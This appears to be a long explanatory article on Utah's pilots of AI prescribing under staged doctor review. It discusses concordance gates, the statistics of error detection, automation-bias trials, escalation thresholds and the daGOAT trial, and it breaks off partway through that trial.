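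### Doctors still approve Nolla's prescriptions

In the first stage, two Utah-licensed doctors must each approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, but some of the news coverage left them out. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) makes this mistake in its title. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026), published on 4 November, has an accurate title, since the patient doesn't have to visit anyone, but its subheading describes an app that can send prescriptions "straight to pharmacies". *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) correctly describes the arrangement as prescribing "under physician oversight".

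The headlines describe what Nolla may do later. As of autumn 2026, doctors were still approving every case. The first stage lasts at least four weeks, so it could not have ended before early November, and the company also needs the state's written approval to begin the next stage.

### The gates compared

Both companies have to pass through gates, which are the conditions for moving from one stage of review to the next.

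| | Legion (renewals) | Nolla (first prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | First 250 requests, by a doctor | First 100 patients, by two doctors, for at least 4 weeks |
| To move on | Over 98% concordance | At least 95% concordance, no missed hard stop, no serious adverse event |
| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly, for at least 8 weeks |
| To move on | Over 99% concordance | The same targets, and written state approval |
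| Sampling audit | Random sample each month | At least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

(The column for Nolla combines the Office's FAQ with the company's own description. ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different version, with one doctor in the first stage and daily checks in the second.)

The Office writes that a pilot must show its concordance "across hundreds of cases" before it leaves prior review, but Nolla's first stage covers only 100 patients. That stage won't produce hundreds of cases unless many of those patients need several prescriptions.

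The bigger step has the lower pass mark and the smaller sample, probably partly because a renewal is close to a yes-or-no decision, whereas two good dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams for the same patient. A mistake with a cream also does less harm. Nolla's ban on missed hard stops is in one respect stricter than Legion's test, which, as the Office summarises it, counts only agreement. Under that wording, Legion could miss a sign of mania and still pass, because it is allowed four disagreements in 250 cases.

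Doctronic would have failed Legion's first gate with its score of 91%, and even with the 97% it scored when second opinions were included. The comparison is a little unfair because Doctronic's AI handles a much wider range of drugs, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on the pass mark and on how a company counts agreement. Nolla has two doctors on every case, so it matters a great deal whether "95% agreement" means that both agreed with the AI or that at least one did. This is unclear from the Office's FAQ.

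Luck also affects the results when the sample is small. If doctors would agree with an AI 93% of the time in the long run, which is below Nolla's mark, it would still have about a 29% chance of scoring 95 or better in a sample of 100 cases. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports for its own system, would fail about one time in five. Legion's larger sample is somewhat more reliable, but an AI with a true rate of 97% would still pass Legion's first gate about one time in eight.

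### What a clean record proves

Agreement rates mostly reflect ordinary cases, so the rate of serious errors is a more useful measure of safety. If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, how often could the AI still be making them?

If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make a clean record very unlikely. The highest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is close to 3/*n* for all but very small samples, which is why dividing three by the sample size works. This rule of three gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

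- No serious error in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.
- For 250 cases, the limit is about 1.2%.
- For 1,000 cases, it is 0.3%.

If Legion's AI renewed 20,000 prescriptions a year, a serious error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors a year, and 0.3% would mean 60. The true rate may well be far lower than either limit, but the reviews alone can't show this. The limits also hold only if later patients resemble the early ones and the company doesn't change the AI. If the company replaces the underlying model after case 250, it should arguably restart the count from zero.

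The ban on missed hard stops has the same problem, but worse, because only some patients should trigger a hard stop. If ten of Nolla's first 100 patients are pregnant, under 18 or otherwise excluded, and the AI stops all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%.

Sampling audits are weaker still at finding rare errors. Suppose that 1 prescription in 1,000 is harmful and that doctors check 100 of the 1,000 that the AI issues each month. Each monthly sample has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of including a harmful prescription. Over a year the chance rises to about 70%, but by then about twelve patients will have received a harmful prescription. On average, nine harmful prescriptions go unchecked for each one that is checked, and the doctor still has to recognise that one. For Nolla, the duty to review every reported adverse event helps, since a patient whose face is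 burning may well complain, but it helps less with harms that nobody connects to the prescription.

### What happens after a serious incident

In a care pathway pilot such as Nolla's, the company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The AI then immediately stops acting without prior approval, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. The company also files monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on concordance, hard stops, escalations and complaints.

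This is one of the best features of the newer agreements. Without it, a staged pilot could only move towards less review, whatever happened to the patients. Because full review is expensive, it also gives the company a strong reason to prevent serious incidents, but also a reason to classify an incident as less than severe. The company will often be the first to know about a bad reaction, and it makes the report itself.

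The return to full review also has to be practical. A company whose doctors had been reviewing only a tenth of its cases would need about ten times as much of their time, or would have to stop prescribing. The Office's FAQ doesn't explain what evidence would let the AI resume. Its account of the renewal pilots mentions monthly reports but neither the 24-hour rule nor the automatic return to full review. It is hard to see why, since a missed sign of suicidal thinking in one of Legion's patients is more urgent than almost any harm an acne cream could cause.

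### Agreement with doctors is not correctness

Even a very large sample would not fully solve the problem, because concordance measures whether a doctor accepts the AI's decision, and a doctor can accept a decision that is wrong.

Doctors disagree with each other, as Doctronic's reviewers did. If two careful doctors would agree on, say, 95% of renewals, it is odd for an AI to agree with its reviewer on more than 99%. The cases may be unusually easy, which is plausible for Legion because of its exclusions. Or the reviewers may be accepting the answer already on the screen, which is called automation bias. A very high agreement rate can therefore be a sign of careless review as well as of a good AI.

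Doctors can also miss the same errors as the AI, because Nolla's reviewers work from information that the AI has collected. If a rash looks like acne in the scan, they may mistake it for acne too. A second doctor helps less with such errors. If each doctor independently missed 20% of the AI's errors, both would miss only 4%, but when the photographs hide an error, both will miss it almost every time. The Office calls the two doctors "independent", presumably meaning independent of each other, since the team overseeing the pilot includes Nolla's own chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul.

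The AI and the doctor also both lack some information, such as the current blood pressure of the man on lisinopril. A pharmacist could measure it, according to a comment quoted in Drug Topics (2026). If it has risen to a dangerous level and he hasn't noticed, the AI will recommend the same dose, the doctor will probably agree, and the case will count towards the pass mark as a success.

### Better evidence than agreement

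Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the staged design itself. Drawing on commentaries by Mello and by the law professor Sara Gerke and colleagues, the group warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In this view, the early reviews give credibility to a later stage in which nobody checks most patients' prescriptions.

The Office replies that gathering evidence is the main reason for these agreements. It argues that a controlled 12-month test lets the state learn how AI performs before anyone changes the law permanently. It also says that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", so a company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage.

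This is a good argument for the first stage, in which doctors approve everything and the state learns something at little risk to patients. It is weaker for the later stages, because the evidence needed to pass each gate is mostly evidence of agreement. The Office has arranged for outside auditing firms and academic health organisations to examine decision logs and stress-test the guardrails. This could help a great deal, depending on what they measure. Three additions would make the evidence much stronger.

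The easiest option is to plant test cases. Evaluators would send the AI fictional patients with known right answers, such as a pregnant woman who mentions her pregnancy only in passing, or a man whose cheerful messages describe three nights without sleep. This puts no real patient at risk, and the evaluators don't have to wait for rare situations to arise. If the AI correctly stops all of 1,000 such cases, the rule of three puts its miss rate on cases of that kind below about 0.3%, a much tighter bound than ten real cases could give. Evaluators could also add some of the same cases to the doctors' queue, with a wrong recommendation attached, to see whether the doctors are paying attention.

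Blinded review would keep doctors from deferring to the AI. The doctor would record a decision before seeing the AI's, or would judge a mixture of human and AI decisions without knowing which were which. This takes longer than approving a decision the AI has already made, but the pilots would need it for only a few hundred cases. It would also show how often doctors agree with each other.

Neither method reveals what is missing from a real patient's file. To learn that, somebody has to check whether patients later went to hospital, stopped the medicine, or turned out to have a different condition. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has put off examining public health outcomes in the Doctronic pilot. Nolla's agreement allows outside validators to receive individual data only with identities removed, which protects privacy but makes it harder to match a prescription with a later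 hospital visit.

Judging an AI by patient outcomes is also slow. If 1 patient in 1,000 comes to serious harm under ordinary care, a study would need more than 23,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that an AI had doubled the rate. None of the review stages comes close to that size. Utah could pool results across its pilots and follow patients for more than a year. This would be worth the trouble because outcomes can reveal errors that the AI, the reviewing doctors and the people writing the test cases all missed.

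## Trials of doctors reviewing an AI's recommendations

Utah's pilots rely on reviewing doctors to notice when an AI's decision is wrong. Agreement rates can't show whether doctors do, but researchers can test this by giving them cases with known answers and deliberately making some of the AI's advice wrong. In the trials so far, doctors have caught some of the errors and missed many, and in some trials their changes made the AI's work worse.

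### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Every doctor had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

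The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, the gap in those three cases was about twice the average. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

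The trial was small, the patients were fictitious, and the AI was wrong far more often than any product a state would be likely to license. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. Other work suggests it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy well below baseline. According to the review, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

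Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, just as a good AI builds trust in ordinary use by giving correct suggestions.

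### Google's AI that waits for a doctor's approval

The Pakistani doctors made their own diagnoses with optional help, whereas Utah's reviewers receive a finished decision to approve or reject. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement closer to Utah's. It used a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, that interviews patients but may not give them a diagnosis or suggest treatment. A second program screens every reply for individual medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, the system drafts a message to the patient and a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A primary care doctor later reads the transcript, edits the drafts, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

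Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario once with AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers worked under the same restrictions as AMIE. The reviewing doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know who had done each interview. Other doctors then graded both the original and the edited notes.

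AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewers accepted AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

But the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnostic quality in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and lowered it in 13, while their edits to the human clinicians' notes generally helped. In 43.3% of scenarios, the graders thought the reviewer had failed to edit AMIE's message appropriately. However, reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved the plans for follow-up. They also often added warnings or moved the patient to a higher level of care, and the scoring may not have captured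 these changes well.

The 13 scenarios support only cautious conclusions. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers had no training in the task and could not question the patient. The researchers did not plant errors, so the study gives no reliable estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work and employed its authors.

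AMIE has since been tested in a real clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could tell patients about possible diagnoses, and a doctor watched every chat live, ready to stop it. None of the chats met the criteria for stopping. The supervising doctors spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it referred to a past operation as a future one.

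This is encouraging, though the study had no comparison group, and a doctor who watches each conversation saves no time. The study team sent AMIE's transcript and summary to the clinician due to see each patient. More worryingly, in 16 of the 60 surveys these clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to read either. The patients still got a normal appointment, so their care depended little on whether the clinician had read these records, but in a prescribing pilot the records may be all that the doctor has.

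### Pharmacists and prescriptions

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors override as many as 95% of the safety alerts from prescribing software, because so many are irrelevant. Clinicians also sometimes follow software when it is wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites one study in which wrong alerts increased prescribing errors, and another in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a machine's wrong diagnoses of an irregular heart rhythm, which led to unnecessary blood thinners for some patients.

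Newer AI systems give fewer useless warnings, and two trials tested them with pharmacists. In one, Ong and colleagues planted 91 prescribing errors in 40 complicated hospital cases. Six pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the AI, although the difference could have been due to chance. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the AI alone found 52% and a pharmacist with the AI found 66%. However, pharmacists did worse at finding inappropriate doses with the AI's help, catching 43% instead of 52%.

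*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital, 62 of which senior pharmacists had judged inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 when they worked alone and 61 when an AI had flagged suspect prescriptions for them. Their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12.

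The AI by itself flagged all 62 bad prescriptions, along with 15 that were fine. The pharmacists dismissed ten of these false alarms and accepted five. They missed only one bad prescription, because they overrode a correct warning.

This is good evidence that an AI can help pharmacists check prescriptions, but weaker evidence that pharmacists can catch an AI's mistakes. The AI missed nothing, so the pharmacists never had to find a problem it had missed. False alarms are also easier to catch than wrong renewals, because an alarm prompts the pharmacist to look at the prescription, while a wrong renewal comes with no warning and looks like all the others. The sample also contained no dangerous drug interactions, which are among the errors that matter most in renewals.

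### How many errors get past the reviewer

A simple model helps to compare these results:

errors that reach patients = the AI's error rate × the share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 80 still reach patients.

Now suppose that the company improves the AI and halves its error rate. If the reviewers stay as careful as before, the errors that reach patients also halve. But reviewers who see even fewer mistakes may start to skim, and then some or all of the improvement disappears. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

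| AI's error rate | Share that reviewers catch | Errors reaching patients, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 80 |
| 1% | 60% | 40 |
| 1% | 20% | 80 |
| 1% | 10% | 90 |

In the last row, a better AI leads to a worse result. Halving the AI's error rate helps only if the share of errors that reviewers miss stays below twice what it was.

An error rate of 2% is plausible. In a trial of AI-assisted pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed answer was wrong in 2.3% of 5,264 readings. But a catch rate of 60% may be too high. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. The paper's counts imply that the AI was wrong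 in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of these, or about a third. In all 31, the doctor had already been right before seeing the AI's answer.

The drop in attention is the least certain part of the model. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, warn that very accurate systems can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors. This is plausible, but the trials that planted errors made them common. Qazi and colleagues put them in half of the flawed group's cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. None of these trials measured how the share of errors caught changes as errors become rarer. The results may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch rare errors, because the reviewers in these trials had many chances to become suspicious.

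### When a doctor makes the result worse

The model leaves out cases in which reviewers change a correct decision to a wrong one. If these are included, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *h* is the share of its correct decisions that they change to wrong ones.

With the same illustrative figures, reviewers of 10,000 decisions fix 120 of the 200 errors. If they wrongly change more than about 120 of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 1.2%, the patients would have been better off with the AI alone, at least by a simple count of errors. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, reviewers could wrongly change up to 15% of its correct decisions before they did more harm than good. A more accurate AI is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on.

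In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI raised doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they would have scored 87.5% if they had copied it every time. They finished with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which the AI was right.

Other trials follow a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to an AI scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the AI alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a system designed for collaboration on 70 doctors. It helped much more: doctors using it scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those with ordinary resources. The AI alone still had the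 highest average, at 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), but its lead over doctors using the system was no longer statistically significant.

Wu and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, with 101 American doctors who wrote treatment plans for real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The AI improved the doctors' plans, but these still scored below those of the leading models alone, largely because the doctors left out good advice that the AI had given them. If they had added all of that advice to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI alone, so they did have something to contribute.

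These results come from trials in which the AI was better than the average participant at the task and both had the same written information. The AI may well be better at prescriptions too, since *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) found that leading models outperform pharmacists across a range of prescription review tasks. But in a clinic, the doctor often has information the AI lacks, because they may know the patient or be able to phone them. In the Boston study, graders who didn't know the source rated AMIE's plans about as highly as the doctors' for safety and appropriateness, but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value. In Shanghai, the pharmacists and the AI together were more accurate than the AI alone, because the pharmacists were fairly good at dismissing its false alarms.

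A simple count of errors also gives every mistake the same weight. In Shanghai the pharmacists raised overall accuracy from 93% to 97.2%, but the number of bad prescriptions that got through rose from none to one. With renewals, a wrongful delay usually does less harm than a wrongful approval. A doctor who wrongly holds up a lisinopril renewal causes a phone call and perhaps a few missed doses, whereas a wrong approval could put someone in hospital. A cautious reviewer could therefore lower the AI's overall accuracy and still make patients safer.

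### Is sign-off a formality?

Critics of these arrangements argue that the reviewer will mainly serve to take the blame. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Clinician's Veto* that clinicians could become answerable for AI actions that they "cannot meaningfully verify". The trials give this some support, since trained doctors followed AI recommendations that contained planted errors, and some clinicians in Boston never opened the file.

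Reviewers also have to catch omissions. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on their specialist cases, more than 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions of something important, such as a necessary test. A reviewer who reads the AI's plan can judge its contents, but has to think through the case afresh to notice what is missing, and that takes roughly the time the AI was supposed to save.

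Agreement figures can also overstate how well review works. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) compared an AI's findings for 277 British patients with a clinician's judgement, and the AI identified every patient whom the clinician thought needed a change. But the clinician had the AI's findings on screen while judging, which the paper acknowledges probably inflated the agreement. Utah's concordance figures may have the same flaw.

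Defenders can reply that reviewers only need to stop the worst errors. There is some evidence that they do. Google's reviewers removed invented facts, and Ong and colleagues' pharmacists improved on the AI most clearly where the potential harm was serious. There is also evidence that doctors don't copy AI output wholesale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, doctors who had received a chatbot's report wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not. But the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a report that was wrong.

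Prior review can catch errors that a careful reader would see in the file, as its defenders argue, but the critics are right that it is likely to miss errors that leave no trace there. On balance it is worth having, but a state that treats it as almost complete protection is relying on a catch rate nobody has measured. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, in which an algorithm prescribed an immune-suppressing drug and doctors could veto its decisions. That was a narrow task in a closely watched group of patients, very different from renewing any of 190 medicines for people at home.

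### Designs that could make review work better

Everett and colleagues tested one part of blinded review, having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer, and found that it made no significant difference to overall scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI was usually right, and these doctors probably followed it more. The trial doesn't show what would have happened if the AI's answers had included planted errors. Chanda and colleagues also had doctors decide first, and when the AI then contradicted a correct answer with a wrong one, the doctors abandoned theirs in 17 of 48 cases.

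Everett and colleagues found that when doctors entered their diagnoses before the AI gave its opinion, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. So a company that wants two independent opinions has to withhold the doctor's diagnoses from the AI, and the AI's from the doctor, until both have given theirs.

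Another idea is to have the AI show its reasons, but this can backfire. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when doctors thought that a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so some wrong answers may have been more convincing for other reasons. *AI Consilium* (2026) also describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

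The remedy with the best evidence is a warning about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgements of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the uncertainty is wide (1.4 to 13.9 points). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

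If the models behind a traffic light all make the same mistake, a green light would make the doctor more likely to trust a wrong recommendation. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, so some variety probably helps. A second AI also doesn't get tired or bored, as a human reviewer can.

None of these trials tested a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. A minimum time may not help. The Shanghai pharmacists were more accurate in half the time because the AI directed them to the right prescriptions, and ten minutes with a file that lacks the potassium result may be no better than one minute. A caseload limit seems more promising, since it would at least address the problem in Boston, where clinicians didn't get round to reading. Reviewers could also use the extra time to look for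 information that the AI didn't have.

Planting errors in the cases doctors review is the other untested idea. Researchers have used planted errors to show automation bias, but those trials didn't examine whether doctors become more careful when they know some of their cases are fake. They probably would, partly because errors would be less rare. Even if they didn't, the company could estimate how often its reviewers catch errors. If they caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. With one fake case in every 50, a test with 100 planted errors would take 5,000 cases. That is manageable for a busy service but far more than the 100 to 250 cases in the first stage of Utah's pilots. A pilot of that size would need a much higher share of fake cases, or a separate test of its reviewers before it starts.

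## When the AI should stop and hand the case to a doctor

Escalation would spare doctors from reviewing most routine cases, but only if the AI is unsure about the cases that need a doctor. In a June 2026 paper, LaRocco and colleagues set out three conditions that an AI should meet before it prescribes alone, and surveyed 136 American prescribers about them.

### The conditions for acting alone

Someone sets a confidence threshold, and the AI must hand every case below it to a doctor. The AI's confidence has to be calibrated, meaning it matches how often the AI is right. Of 1,000 renewals that a calibrated AI rates as 99% likely to be correct, about 990 are correct. If the AI is overconfident and only 900 are correct, a 99% threshold lets through ten times as many errors as expected.

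However, calibration isn't enough by itself. The AI also needs to be less confident about the cases it gets wrong. Suppose it gives every renewal a confidence of 98% and is right 98% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which renewals to send to a doctor, because the wrong ones get the same score as the right ones.

LaRocco and colleagues also want the AI to distinguish between two reasons for doubt. Sometimes several drugs would be reasonable and the evidence doesn't clearly favour any of them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. At other times, the AI has seen too few patients like the current one, which is epistemic uncertainty. They argue that the doctor should see a summary of the competing options when the evidence is ambiguous, but no recommendation when the AI has too little data. Otherwise automation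 bias might lead the doctor to accept a suggestion that has no sound basis. Real patients often present both problems at once, as they acknowledge, so the AI may not be able to separate the two neatly.

The remaining condition is a record of the reasoning behind each decision. Accuracy figures from before launch can't show why the AI renewed a particular patient's prescription, or whether it still behaves as it did in testing. But a language model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. An auditor can more easily verify what information the AI had, which version of the model was running, how confident it was and what the threshold was at the time. The auditor would probably also learn more from these facts than from the explanation.

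### Setting the threshold

Each escalation takes up a doctor's time and makes the patient wait, so the threshold should depend on how much harm an error would do. The AI should escalate when:

(chance of error without review − chance of error with review) × cost of the harm > cost of the review

Suppose a doctor's review costs $20 and cuts the chance of an error from 1% to 0.4%. If an error would do $50,000 of harm, the review prevents 0.006 × $50,000 = $300 of harm on average, so the AI should escalate. If an error would do $1,000 of harm, the review prevents $6 of harm on average and isn't worth its cost. The review breaks even when an error would do about $3,300 of harm. These numbers are illustrative, and people will disagree about what price to put on a stroke, but any threshold implies some price. Harm from delay should also count against the review, such as the doses a patient misses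 after running out of tablets while waiting.

The review in this example removes 60% of errors. If that share stays the same, the rule gives a different threshold for each level of harm:

| Harm from an error | Escalate if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3.3% |
| $50,000 | 0.067% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0033% |

A single threshold for all of Doctronic's roughly 190 drugs would therefore make little sense. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* likewise recommends thresholds specific to the task and adjusted for risk. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) cites formal work on when a system should abstain, dating back to 1970. Its own method combines the prescriptions a model suggests under different versions of its instructions, and defers to a doctor when those prescriptions vary too much.

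The strictest thresholds are very hard to test. By the rule of three, a company would need about 4,500 error-free cases in which the AI claimed to be that sure to show that its error rate in such cases is below 0.067%. None of Utah's gates requires close to that many. A confidence score therefore can't justify letting the AI act alone on the most dangerous drugs, and it is safer to send every case involving them to a doctor or leave them off the formulary.

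Under this rule, the AI should escalate less often when reviewers are careless, because each review prevents less harm. If reviewers remove only 20% of errors, the threshold for a $50,000 harm rises from 0.067% to 0.2%. This is a reason to improve the reviews, or to have the AI refuse doubtful requests and send patients to their own doctors.

### What prescribers want from an AI

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 102 doctors, 30 nurse practitioners and four physician assistants. Most were familiar with AI, and 86% already used it at work. The researchers recruited them through email lists at several institutions, but most came from a single university hospital system. People with strong views are also more likely to answer a survey like this, and the researchers think the results probably lean somewhat against AI.

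Few respondents wanted AI to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest for renewals of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. For renewals of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, support was about 5% or less, and more than 83% of respondents were opposed.

The survey then described an AI that automatically stops and sends a case to a clinician when its calibrated confidence is too low. About two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) chose the answer that they would not let AI prescribe without this mechanism. They may include people who oppose all AI prescribing, who had no better answer to choose, so the result doesn't show that two-thirds would accept AI prescribing with the mechanism.

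Respondents also compared two AIs with one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse for safety) to 5 (much better). The AI with calibrated escalation scored 3.71 on average, and the one with uncalibrated escalation scored 2.06. So they thought unreliable escalation was worse than none. That makes sense if doctors would relax because they expected the AI to warn them.

Regulators, independent clinical boards and panels that include patients together got 59.5% of the answers on who should set the threshold, but no single body got a majority. AI companies got 5.3%.

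When the AI was uncertain because several drugs were reasonable, 71% of respondents wanted to see the options with a confidence value for each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. When it was uncertain because its training data contained few similar patients, 46.9% wanted only the clinical data, and 36.9% wanted the options. These answers support LaRocco and colleagues' distinction, but not a strict rule against showing a recommendation when the training data contains few similar patients. Nearly a quarter (22.7%) said they would approach both situations the same way.

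Finally, respondents rated how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the doctor and the patient each were for a serious drug reaction, on a scale from 0 to 5. They rated four versions of the case. In two, the AI prescribed without consulting anyone or disclosing its confidence. In the other two, it disclosed its confidence and escalated the case to the doctor, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Within each pair, the AI was very confident in one version and unsure in the other.

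In every version, respondents on average held the organisations more responsible than the individuals, but the average for individuals understates the doctor's share of the blame because it includes the patient, who always scored lowest. When the AI had acted alone, its company got 0.29 points more blame if the AI had been confident than if it had been unsure. A doctor who had approved an escalated prescription got 0.16 points less blame if the AI had been confident.

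LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when an AI discloses its doubts and lets them make a real decision. That is plausible, but the 0.16-point difference is small and comes from an exploratory comparison. The versions with and without escalation also differed in several ways at once. The survey had no question directly about records of the AI's reasoning, so it supports that condition less than the other two. In the written comments, respondents' main worry was that clinicians would be blamed for the AI's mistakes. One respondent wrote that anyone taking on liability should be paid for it.

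### The daGOAT trial

LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published trial of autonomous AI prescribing, which Chen, Cao and colleagues ran and reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The patients had received blood stem cells from donors who were only partly matched. After such a transplant, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's body. This is called graft-versus-host disease, and its severe acute form is a leading cause of death after these transplants. Ruxolitinib, an immunosuppressant, may prevent it, but the drug can also increase the risk of infection and lower blood counts, so doctors have reason not to give it to everyone.

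An algorithm called daGOAT estimates which patients need it. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation*, describe how they built it from the records of 584 adults and 45 children at one hospital in Tianjin, China. For adults, the records included 194 measurements that change over time. Each day the algorithm calculates:

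risk score = baseline risk from the transplant + contributions of each available measurement over the past 14 days

The same reading can contribute differently to the score on day 5 and day 25. In a test on 65 later adult patients, the day 23 score ranked a patient who went on to develop severe disease above one who didn't about 94% of the time. The figure was 78% in tests on the larger group of earlier patients. Both figures measure how well the algorithm ranks patients, not whether its risk estimates are calibrated.

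The trial ran from January 2023 to December 2024 at the same hospital. According to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2022), it enrolled 115 participants in a single group. Patients the algorithm rated high-risk were to get 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day, those rated moderate-risk 2.5 mg twice a day, and those rated low-risk only the usual preventive treatment. A doctor could veto each prescription. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a survey plan by members of the same team, defines an "AI prescription" as one that goes ahead unless the doctor vetoes it after a review.

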